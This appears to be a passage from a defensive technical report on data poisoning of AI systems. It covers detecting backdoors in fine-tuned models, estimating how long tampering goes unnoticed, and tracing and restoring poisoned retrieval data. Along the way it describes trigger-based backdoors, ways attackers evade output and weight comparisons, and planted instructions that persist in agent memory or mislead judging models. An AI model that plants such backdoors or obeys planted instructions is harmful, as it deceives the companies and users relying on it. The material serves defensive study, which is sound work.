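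The agent also has to read the file that the training program used, or it may search clean data for an explanation of a poisoned model. The company can check this by comparing the file's hash with the one recorded when training began. An intruder might also add text to the dataset to convince the agent that everything is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

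### Comparing answers with the base model's

If the company no longer has the exact training file, it can still compare the new model with the base model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for attacks that insert a name, a sentence or a type of content into a model's answers on one kind of task, such as writing verse. These attacks have no trigger word, because the task itself sets them off.

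Their method has two stages. In the first, both models read the same prompts from 141 tasks, each followed by the base model's own answer. At each position in the answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next words. If these are $p$ for the new model and $q$ for the base model, and $m$ is their average, the difference is

$$D_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{m(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}.$$

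This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if both models give every word the same probability and about 0.69 if they have no likely words in common. Suppose the next word must be one of two supplier names. If the base model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10.

Harmless training changes these probabilities too, so the first stage only shortlists the three tasks with the largest average divergence. In the second stage, both models write 90 answers for each of those tasks. The method raises an alarm if some string appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers and in none of the base model's.

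Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned Llama models and 108 poisoned Qwen models. It identified the targeted task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the models it missed had been poisoned by attacks that hardly worked. The method caught 45 of the 53 Llama models that inserted the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers on the targeted task.

The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues. Both the shortlist and the comparison with the base model were important for limiting false alarms. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

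There are several ways to miss an attack:

- **The task isn't on the list.** When the researchers removed the targeted task from the 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.
- **Harmless training hides the change.** In a test with 12 poisoned models, the method identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought this back to eight, although in another test a list that long flagged three of eight clean models.
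- **The attacker varies the wording.** One attack rotated among five aliases for the same target, so none of them appeared in 60% of the answers.

The supplier backdoor would also go undetected if the test questions left out the product code. The company knows its own product codes, so it could group the questions by product and treat each group as a task. Sun and colleagues got encouraging results with other ways of grouping prompts. In one published attack that affected only certain types of request, such as writing Python code, the first stage ranked the affected type first among 47 groups for all four pairs of models tested.

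### Looking inside the weights

A company that has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can compare them. Fine-tuning always changes weights, so the size of the change means little without a reference. For each poisoned model, Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean one with the same settings and the same data minus the poisoned half. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's.

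The poisoned model had moved 2.20 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters, and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion. Differences in activations were smaller, at 1.04 and 1.20 times. The method is awkward for a deployer because it needs clean data to train the reference model, and a company with such data could deploy the reference model instead. It makes more sense for checking whether a model already in service was poisoned.

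*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to find out what the change in the weights does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the base model's weights from the new model's and split the difference into simpler parts:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is an internal pattern that the model now responds to differently, $u_i$ is the direction in which this difference shifts the model's internal state, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. For each of the strongest directions in each layer, the method ranks the words it estimates the direction would make more likely in the output. If a model mentions whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

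The best version put a word related to the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it among many lists. Their backdoors may also have left unusually clear traces, because the trigger appeared in half of the training examples for one backdoor and a fifth for another, compared with 1% of the examples in the supplier file.

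The company might look for the trigger itself by examining the parts of the weights that read a layer's input. This method sometimes ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same trigger with normal answers. A product code found this way is therefore only a candidate, and the company has to check whether adding it to a question changes the answer.

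Attackers can largely defeat comparisons of outputs and activations by penalising the model during training for departing from the base model on ordinary text. They can also make the difference in weights hard to interpret by reordering the model's internal units without changing what it computes. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both tactics.

Both of these evasions require control of the training program or the finished weights, so comparing weights may work better against an intruder who can only edit examples than the adversarial tests suggest. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) often recovered part of the trigger as the top candidate from a vocabulary of tens of thousands without running the model. Its method needs a set of clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and here too an attacker who controls training can suppress the signal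 without weakening the backdoor.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

A company may have neither the base model nor the training data, for example if it downloaded a fine-tuned model. Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation, which needs only the model's own files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner uses this in four steps:

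1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.
4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like triggers.

A trigger leaves three signs in step 3. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from what it writes without the trigger. The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

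Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner had a low rate of false alarms in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when a backdoor's trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft describes it as one part of a wider defence.

Other researchers have found clear limits to the released scanner. Sun and colleagues ran it on four models with trigger words, and it flagged two. In both, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models whose bias depended on the task, because they had no trigger to find.

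Triggers based on a theme are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor related to Harry Potter. When the researchers sampled 512 outputs by letting the model write freely, only one related to the theme. They tested the idea of sampling memorised text, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the scanner would have little text to analyse if the theme appeared so rarely. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct this kind of trigger from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

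A positive result can also mislead an investigator. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for it were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model break its rules without a planted trigger. The company can try the suspicious input on the base model. If it has the same effect there, fine-tuning probably didn't cause it.

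In the supplier case, the trigger would suit the scanner because it is short and fixed. The answers would suit it less well because their wording would vary, even though they recommend the same company. Searching the training file for the trigger would be easier, if the right version is still available.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Many companies send their training file to a model provider and never receive the weights. They can still run several of these checks.

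| Check | Possible without the weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a signed snapshot | Yes | Needs a copy from before the tampering |
| Word-frequency filter or language-model judge | Yes | Misses poison that reads like ordinary data |
| Clustering or spectral signatures | Yes, using vectors from a separate embedding model | Needs the poison to stand out from the rest |
| Auditing agent with the data and both models | Yes | Missed over 40% of attacks at 1% false alarms |
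| Comparison of answers with the base model's | Yes, with some conditions on the interface | Misses behaviour that the test questions don't set off |
| Sampling at high temperature | If the provider allows a high enough setting | The auditor must recognise the hidden behaviour |
| Monitoring an agent's commands | Yes, if the company runs the commands itself | Tested against one malicious command |
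| Weight comparison or Microsoft's scanner | No | The provider would have to run it |

Egler and colleagues carried out their whole study through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, so a company can audit a model fairly thoroughly without its weights. Localize-and-Detect needs the probabilities of possible next words, but the five most likely were enough for the first stage to shortlist the right task for 76 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 when it used all the probabilities. The provider must also let the company supply the beginning of an answer, so that both models continue from the same text. The second stage needs only ordinary answers.

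Access to the weights did not help Sun and colleagues find the targeted task. When they compared the models' internal states instead of their word probabilities, they shortlisted the right task for only 25 to 29 of the 108 models. They did better only when they also had extra clean models for reference. So the main disadvantage of working through a provider's interface is that defenders can't use methods that search the weights for an unknown trigger.

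For the supplier job, the company should spend most of its effort checking the file. It can compare the file with a signed snapshot, explain every difference, and record the hash of what it uploads. After training, it can ask both models the same supplier questions with and without each product code, and look for codes that change the recommendation only in the new model. This could catch the backdoor even if the company overlooked the 100 edits, because the trigger is one of the product codes it tests. If the trigger were an unusual phrase that appeared only in the altered examples, the company would have to find the phrase in the data before it could test it.

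## Estimating how long tampering could go unnoticed

The supplier backdoor described above could go unnoticed in a model for months before anyone typed the right product code. A company needs a rough idea of such delays to decide how long to keep its logs and old copies of its data. Security firms publish figures on how quickly victims discover intruders, but an intruder's changes can stay hidden much longer than the intruder.

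### Three clocks

Suppose an intruder breaks in on 1 March and changes a supplier's bank details in one chunk on 10 March. The company discovers the break-in on 15 March and locks the intruder out. An employee first receives the wrong bank details on 2 April. On 20 May, after the supplier asks about missing payments, the company realises that the system has been giving wrong answers. The company finds the altered chunk on 8 June.

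| Clock | Starts with | Stops when the company | Length in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | The break-in | Discovers the intruder | 14 days |
| Behaviour | The first affected answer | Realises that the answers are wrong | 48 days |
| Data | The change | Finds the altered item | 90 days |

The clocks can stop in any order. A nightly comparison with a signed snapshot would have found the altered chunk by 11 March, before the company knew about the intruder or anyone had received a wrong answer. If nobody asked about this supplier, the behaviour clock would never start, and the false details could stay in the store for years.

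### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a system before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

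Intruders stayed much longer when they used BRICKSTORM, malware that suspected Chinese espionage groups hide on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports an average dwell time of 393 days. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, so a typical victim would have lost the records of roughly the first 300 days. Yoder and colleagues found that the traces of the original break-in were gone in many of these cases.

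None of these figures measures data tampering. Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intruder, whether or not anyone has checked the data. It also covers only discovered intrusions, so undetected ones can't raise the median.

Attackers who announce themselves also shorten the average time to detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that attackers did this in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. Somebody who has quietly changed a supplier's bank details would not announce it.

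SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the 602 breached organisations in IBM's 2026 survey took an average of 183 days to identify a breach, which is 13 times Mandiant's median. The samples differ, and 183 days is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a lot. The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is also a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians of 14 and 122 days.

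There appears to be no published measurement of how long it takes to discover altered data in an AI system. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives no separate discovery time for attacks on AI models or applications, though about one in five organisations reported one. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns that malicious inputs can stay in a system indefinitely, which is plausible because a false passage doesn't expire.

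### Changes that outlast the intruder

Laboratory tests show that tampering can keep working without further action by the attacker. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between tasks. They added a malicious instruction once, to something the agent read during one task, then gave the agent further ordinary tasks, in sequences of up to 60. The instruction could still affect later tasks with all five memory systems they tested. It could survive in the original note, or the agent could repeat it in new notes.

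In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted documents that looked like company policy in a store shared by three agents. The documents told the agents to include prohibited customer or patient identifiers in their reports. Within five sessions, a measure of how often the agents left these identifiers out had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was still there when the test ended at session 20. Twenty sessions take less than three weeks if a company produces a report every day, but five years if it produces one every quarter.

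Intruders can also clean up before anyone looks. Yoder and colleagues report that in several BRICKSTORM cases, the malware was no longer on the compromised systems and investigators found it only in old backup images. An intruder who altered a chunk and then restored the original before leaving would likewise make the live store look clean.

### Accidental faults at Anthropic

The closest evidence for the behaviour clock comes from accidental faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On 26 March 2026, an update introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug 15 days after the update. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic's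 own use and tests did not reproduce the problems.

A second fault came from a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April to shorten answers. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and it removed the line on 20 April.

An earlier bug lasted longer, degrading a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September 2025, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Another bug ended on 5 September, but Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models a week later.

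All these periods end when the problem was repaired, so somebody noticed it earlier than they suggest. Deliberate tampering would still probably take longer to notice. Anthropic has a huge number of users, and a programmer can easily tell when an agent keeps forgetting what it is doing. A plausible wrong figure that three employees see each day would attract far fewer complaints.

### A simple model of the delay

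Without direct measurements, a company can make a rough estimate. Suppose an altered item affects $r$ answers a day, and each affected answer has a probability $p$ that somebody will report it and trace it to the item. If the answers are independent and both numbers stay constant, then

$$\text{mean delay}=\frac{1}{rp}\ \text{days}.$$

If $r$ is 3 and $p$ is 1/200, the mean delay is about 67 days. If the item affects only one answer a month, the mean delay is 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

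The value of $p$ is likely to be low because several things have to go right. Suppose users notice a fifth of the wrong answers and report a quarter of those they notice, and investigators trace a tenth of the reports to the data. Then

$$p=0.2\times 0.25\times 0.1=\frac{1}{200}.$$

These shares are invented, but a company could estimate its own by planting a few harmless errors and counting how many its staff report and trace. It can find $r$ by counting how many logged answers used each chunk.

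For most chunks, $r$ will be far below 3. If a system gives 10,000 answers a day, uses ten chunks for each, and stores 4 million chunks, the average chunk contributes to an answer once every 40 days. With $p$ at 1/200, the mean delay would be 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

The delay also varies a lot around its mean. The chance that a change is still undiscovered after $t$ days is

$$e^{-rpt}.$$

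In the 67-day example, the company would find half of such changes within 46 days, but 26% would still be hidden after 90 days and 5% after 200.

The average number of affected answers before discovery is $1/p$, or 200 here, regardless of $r$. An intruder who wants one employee to pay one invoice into the wrong account may need only one affected answer.

### Where the model can go wrong

The formula uses a single value of $p$, but some changes are much harder to notice than others. Suppose half of all changes are fairly obvious, with $p$ at 0.009, and half are subtle, with $p$ at 0.001. The average $p$ is still 1/200. With three affected answers a day, the obvious changes take an average of 37 days to discover and the subtle ones 333 days, so the overall average is 185 days instead of the 67 that the formula gives using the average $p$. A careful intruder would choose a subtle change, so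 333 days is the more useful figure for planning.

A constant $r$ is also unrealistic for information that people need only at certain times. Suppose people use a tax figure 1,095 times a year, or three times a day on average, but all of those uses fall in January. If an intruder changes the figure on 1 February, nobody will see the change for 11 months. In January, the change would affect about 35 answers a day, and someone would discover it in six days on average, for a total delay of about 340 days.

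The answers may not be independent either. If the same analyst receives all three affected answers every day and believes the first, they will probably believe the next hundred too. The company would then discover the change either almost at once or not for a very long time. Dependence can also help detection, because people take several similar complaints more seriously than a single one.

If the company waits for such a cluster before investigating, it adds to the delay. With the shares above, three affected answers a day produce 0.15 complaints a day, so five complaints take an average of 33 days to arrive.

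The investigation may also identify the wrong cause. Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods of finding the cause on 64 failures caused by planted documents. The first attributed all 64 to the model, the second attributed 32 to the model and was right about the rest, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. Because every failure had the same kind of cause, the test can't show whether the second method did better than guessing. The experiments used fairly small open models, and human investigators with a good log might do much better. But if a company always responds to such complaints by retraining the model, it never traces them to the data, so $p$ is zero however many users complain.

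The chance of noticing tampering may also be close to zero when other software reads the answers. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks with poisoned datasets and reports that they very rarely detected the poisoning. When they found something odd, such as a statistical anomaly, they attributed it to mistakes in the research method rather than malice. They often invented explanations for surprising results, partly by citing real scientific literature. A company that passes answers from one agent to another should therefore count only the answers that a person eventually checks.

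### How a daily check changes the estimate

A daily integrity check compares every item with its signed hash, so the time it takes to detect tampering doesn't depend on $r$ or $p$. If an intruder makes an unsigned edit at a random time, the next check finds it half a day later on average. That is over 100 times faster than the 67 days in the example, and the difference is far greater for a chunk that people rarely use. An intruder who knows the schedule could make the edit just after a check, but the next check would still find it within a day.

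The check can miss an edit that the intruder reverses quickly. An edit that lasts 15 minutes has only about a 1% chance of being present when a daily check reads the item. If software turns the false text into a memory note during those 15 minutes, and the system signs its own notes automatically, later checks will accept the note.

The check never detects a change that has a valid signature, as in the SolarWinds case, where SolarWinds itself signed the intruders' code. The company then has to rely on people noticing wrong answers, and the estimate is again $1/(rp)$.

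Combining the two kinds of change into one average would be misleading. Suppose nine in ten changes are unsigned and take half a day to find, and the tenth has a valid signature and takes 67 days. The average is about seven days, but the company would find nearly all the changes within a day and should expect to wait months for the rest.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

A company can also look for changed behaviour by testing the system regularly instead of waiting for complaints. If a behaviour appears on a share $f$ of test inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

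$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For a behaviour that appears on 0.1% of inputs, a 95% chance of seeing it once requires

$$n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2,$$

which means 2,995 tests. At 100 tests a night, that takes 30 nights.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad answer. If they recognise only half, the company needs 5,990 tests for the same 95% chance.

The tests also have to be independent. A company might run 3,000 tests by asking each of 300 questions ten times. If the behaviour depends only on the question, the repetitions add nothing, and the chance of seeing it falls from 95% to about 26%. Repetition is more useful when a model gives varied answers to the same question. The poisoned agents described above ran their hidden command on 2.1% or more of ordinary requests at a high temperature setting. At 2.1%, 142 independent tests would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

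A secret trigger breaks the calculation because $f$ describes the test inputs, while the attacker chooses what sets off the behaviour. Suppose the trigger is a random string of eight lowercase letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such strings, so ordinary test questions would almost certainly not contain the attacker's. $f$ is then effectively zero, and increasing the number of ordinary tests from 3,000 to 3 million would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker can still set it off at any time by typing the string.

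Testing every product code, as suggested above for the supplier model, is also quicker than random testing. If the trigger is one of 1,000 codes, testing each code once is certain to find it within 1,000 tests, whereas picking codes at random would take 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of including it.

### How long to keep the logs

A company that traces a wrong answer to an altered chunk can look up the change only if the log entry still exists. The table gives the delay model's estimates of how often the entry would already have expired.

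| Logs kept for | Entry gone, mean delay of 67 days | Entry gone, mean delay of 333 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 26% | 76% |
| 180 days | 7% | 58% |
| 1 year | 0.4% | 33% |
| 3 years | Less than 0.1% | 4% |

To have a 95% chance of still having the entry, a company should keep its logs for about three times the mean delay. The six-month minimum mentioned above for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act is nearly enough for the 67-day case but far too short for the subtle changes. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and a seasonal figure like the one in the tax example would require keeping logs for at least a year.

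Mandiant recommends keeping logs for well over 90 days, sending them to a central store immediately, and setting an alert for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

Records of changes take little space. At the 512 bytes per event that Agent Flight Recorder uses, a company that logs 10,000 changes a day would need less than 6 gigabytes for three years. Full prompts and answers take more space, and the company may have to delete them sooner for privacy reasons.

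For an item that affects one answer a month, the mean delay is 200 months, so the company would need to keep its logs for 50 years. Checking the item itself every day is much more realistic than keeping logs that long.

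## Tracing the damage and restoring clean data

Good logs and old copies let a company undo tampering, but restoring data hastily can destroy the evidence of what the intruder changed. Suppose an employee reports on 1 October that the company's assistant gave the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the security team finds signs of an intruder.

### The order of work

1. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the live store, with its vectors, metadata and index, and the logs and agent memories to a place the intruder can't reach. It also turns off automatic deletion, which would otherwise remove another old snapshot and another day of logs every night.
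2. Stop writes and training jobs. This includes the software that turns conversations into memory notes, which could otherwise keep copying false text into new places.
3. Replace keys and passwords, working from a machine the intruder never controlled.
4. Bound the period of exposure.
5. Find the altered items.
6. Restore them, and rebuild everything made from them.
7. Test the result, then allow writes again.

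The first two steps can conflict, because copying millions of chunks may take hours. If an agent can pay invoices, the team should disable that ability immediately and make the copies afterwards.

Changing every password may not lock the intruder out. Kutscher describes attackers who exploited badly configured certificate settings to create administrator accounts that still worked after passwords were changed. So the team also has to look for accounts and certificates created during the break-in.

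The period of exposure should start at the last moment when the company can show its data was clean, which may be well before the first bad edit it knows about. It ends when the team has removed the intruder's access, including any access through copied signing keys.

NIST, the US standards agency, covers much of this work in three practice guides on data integrity from 2020, one on protecting data, one on detecting and responding to attacks, and one on recovery. The recovery guide shows how to work out which data changed, when and by whom, and which backup is safe to restore. The guides cover ordinary files and databases, so a company has to extend the plan to vectors, agent notes and model weights on its own.

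### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

The best way to find altered chunks is to compare the store with a clean snapshot. If no clean snapshot exists, the team can work backwards from the wrong answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a tool for finding the poisoned passages behind a reported answer. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question, and a language model judges whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The tool sets aside the passages that do, retrieves replacements and repeats until it has found at least five that don't. In tests with three attacks on three datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

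Much the same team later found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The planted passages contained instructions that also misled the judging model.

Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's verdict. It first decides how far down the search results to look. It gives the model the passages ranked 1 to 5, then those ranked 6 to 10, and so on, and stops when half of these batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second doesn't, the tool examines ten passages. For each passage $u$, it measures:

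- how close the passage's vector is to the question's, $E(u)$
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, $S(u)$
- how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question, $G(u)$

It converts each measurement to a number of standard deviations above or below the average, shown by a bar, and takes the mean:

$$\text{responsibility}(u)=\frac{\bar E(u)+\bar S(u)+\bar G(u)}{3}$$

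Finally, it sorts the passages into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. The table gives the ranges for nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

| Tool | Attacker's aim | Poisoned passages missed | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A false answer | 0–1% | 2–6% |
| RAGForensics | A refusal | 54–87% | 0–4% |
| RAGOrigin | A false answer | 0% | 0–3% |
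| RAGOrigin | A refusal | 0% | 0–3% |

RAGOrigin did about as well on a store of 16.7 million passages, and also when the attacker had deleted every passage containing the right answer. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

These rates apply only to the passages the tool examines. If it examines 20 genuine passages per investigation and wrongly flags 3% of them, the team can expect about three false positives in every five investigations, few enough for a person to check.

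A bigger problem is that sorting passages into two clusters always labels one "poisoned", even if nobody has tampered with them. The researchers therefore suggest first asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake probably comes from the model. This check identified 97% of ordinary errors in their tests, but it probably works less well on a company's private facts. A model that wasn't trained on the supplier's bank details can't reproduce an old account number without the passages, so a page that is merely outdated could look like an attack.

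Both tools also rely on honest error reports from users. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the tool would flag the passages that support that answer. The team should compare each flagged passage with its source document before removing it.

The tests mostly used planted passages, five for each question, so they provide little evidence of how well the tools would detect a genuine passage with one changed number. The third measurement might still expose such a passage, because the passage would make the wrong account number much easier to predict. If the intruder changed only a vector, the tools could flag a genuine document that should not have been in the results, so the team should check the vector as well as the text.

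### Finding the exact words

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, trace an answer to particular words within a passage. Their method, RAGCharacter, needs a log of the full prompt behind each answer. It first hides the text in the prompt that matches the wrong answer and asks the model again. If the wrong answer persists, the method hides one passage at a time to find the one with the most influence, then narrows the search to a sentence and a phrase. It keeps halving that phrase as long as hiding the shorter piece still stops the wrong answer.

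For the supplier, this might narrow the search from a three-page contract to a single account number. The team would know which fact to check in the source document and which other passages to search for the same number.

Cui and Liu scored the method with F1, which is 1 when the marked characters exactly match the planted ones and 0 when they don't overlap. Averaged over six language models, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 0.14 on Natural Questions, mainly because they mark whole passages. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to mark phrases scored between 0.36 and 0.82 with four of the models.

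A logged prompt also still contains the false text if the intruder has since restored the original passage. A tool that searches the live store would then find nothing. But the log has to be trustworthy, and Cui and Liu exclude tampering with the infrastructure from their study.

The method works best when the wrong answer appears in the passage word for word. It can't find a passage that the intruder deleted, because that passage is no longer in the prompt to hide. Cui and Liu didn't test whether removing the marked words would still fix the answer after the company rebuilt its index. Replacing the whole passage with a verified original is safer than cutting out the suspicious phrase.

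### Harm that nobody has reported

All three methods start from a known bad answer, so they miss any false passage whose effects nobody has noticed. Refusals are especially easy to overlook because users may treat "I don't know" as a limitation of the product. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time.

One traced passage can still lead to many others. If the write log shows that the account loader-2 changed the bank details at 2:14 on 10 June, the team should examine everything else written by that account or by other accounts on the same machine. The team can also create its own error reports by asking the system for every supplier's bank details and comparing the answers with signed contracts. Each mismatch is another starting point for the tracing tools.

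### Copies that survive the correction

Correcting a source document doesn't automatically change the copies made from it. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language article on data poisoning, tested this with an invented refund policy. An unapproved edit changed the refund period from 30 days to 180, and the software rebuilt the searchable copy from the edited version. Eric then revoked the edit in the source records, but the search still returned the 180-day policy in all five runs. It returned the correct policy only after another rebuild. The experiment used one document and simple word matching, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

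A real system can have many more kinds of copy:

| Copy | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Chunks, vectors and index entries | Rebuild them from the restored text |
| Cached searches and answers | Clear them on every server |
| Summaries and agent notes | Delete the affected ones, and regenerate them if the originals still exist |
| Logged conversations | Keep them as evidence, but bar them from training |
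| Fine-tuning files | Rebuild them without the affected examples |
| Fine-tuned models | Withdraw them, then retrain |
| Snapshots from the period of exposure | Label them as contaminated, so that nobody restores one later |

Provenance records make these copies much easier to find. The team starts with the altered chunk's hash and lists everything that used the chunk as an input, then everything that used those items, and so on until nothing new appears. Suppose the false bank details went into 35 answers, and the software turned three of those conversations into agent notes. The notes influenced 11 later answers, and a training script picked up six of the conversations containing the earlier or later answers.

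The list then grows enormously, because every answer from the retrained model depends slightly on those six examples. Deleting all those answers would be pointless, but the team can remove the files and notes that contain the false details, then test whether the model's behaviour has changed.

### When no clean snapshot remains

Suppose the investigation shows that the tampering began on 1 June, 122 days before the report. This matches the median dwell time for espionage cases given in the previous section. The company takes a snapshot every night and keeps each one for 30 days.

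| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May | The company takes its last clean snapshot |
| 1 June | The intruder makes the first change |
| 30 June | The company's software deletes the 31 May snapshot |
| 1 September | The company takes the oldest snapshot that still exists in October |
| 1 October | An employee reports the wrong bank details |

The company had a clean copy for the first month and none for the next 93 days. Comparing the September snapshots with one another would show what changed in September, but it would miss an edit from 10 June because all of them contain it. Restoring the oldest snapshot would bring back 92 days of possible tampering.

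If $R$ is how long the company keeps snapshots and $D$ is the time from the first change to its discovery, a clean copy survives only if

$$R>D.$$

Keeping snapshots for 122 days wouldn't be enough either, since half of the espionage cases lasted at least that long. Keeping every nightly copy for two years would be expensive, but the company could keep 30 daily, 26 weekly and 24 monthly copies, for a total of 80 instead of 730. In this example, the newest clean weekly copy would be at most a week older than the first change.

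The company could also make a signed list of every chunk's hash each night and keep these lists much longer than the snapshots. For 4 million chunks, a year of lists takes about 47 gigabytes. If 3.97 million live chunks match the list from 31 May, and approved updates explain all but 100 of the other 30,000, only those 100 need investigating. The list also shows which chunks were deleted, but it can't be used to restore any text.

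Without snapshots or hash lists, the team has to rebuild the chunks from the source files. It should also check those files against their signatures or version histories, and confirm the most important facts with someone outside the system. For bank details, that means calling the supplier on a number from an old paper contract.

The team can't rebuild agent notes from source files, so the safest choice is to delete every note written since 1 June, including many harmless ones.

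The clean 31 May snapshot would lack four months of legitimate updates and still contain documents that the company has since withdrawn, perhaps because a customer asked it to delete personal data. Before using the snapshot, the team therefore has to reapply the approved additions, edits and deletions in order, then sign the result under a new version number so that the rollback checks accept it.

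### Backups that an intruder can reach

A backup is no help if the intruder can delete it. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups attacked backup systems in 2025 and that attackers deleted backups from cloud storage. Some groups encrypted the storage beneath virtual machines, which simultaneously disabled every machine that depended on it.

Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's main system for managing accounts and keeping them in immutable storage, where files can't be changed or deleted before a set date, ideally even by an administrator. An intruder then can't log in to the backup system with an ordinary administrator's stolen password, and can't erase the existing copies even if they get in another way.

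Immutable storage doesn't check its contents, so it will preserve poisoned chunks along with clean ones. If the company in the example had kept its 30 nightly snapshots in immutable storage, every one would still have been contaminated. An intruder might also shorten the retention period for future backups, or destroy the key that decrypts the old ones. The company needs to keep that key separately and set an alert for changes to the backup settings.

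The team should also practise restoring the whole system, because a backup that contains the text but not the embedding model, index settings or system prompts may not give the same answers. Before reopening the restored system, the team should check every hash, recompute the vectors, repeat the questions that originally gave wrong answers, and confirm that the intruder's credentials no longer work.

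### Retraining a model or trying to repair it

If a model was fine-tuned on altered examples, the most reliable remedy is to go back to weights from before the tampering and train again. To do this, the company needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) whose hash it recorded before 1 June.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on the 15th of each month, always starting from the previous version, and the June run was the first that could have used poisoned data. The May version is the last clean one, and the versions from June through September may all carry the same backdoor. The company can return to the May version and repeat the four rounds with checked data, or start again from the provider's base model.

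The team may not have to remove every planted example. If the intruder planted 100 and the team finds 90, the remaining ten are fewer than Souly and colleagues needed to create a reliable backdoor in their experiments. An attack designed to work with fewer examples could still succeed, so the company should also audit the new model.

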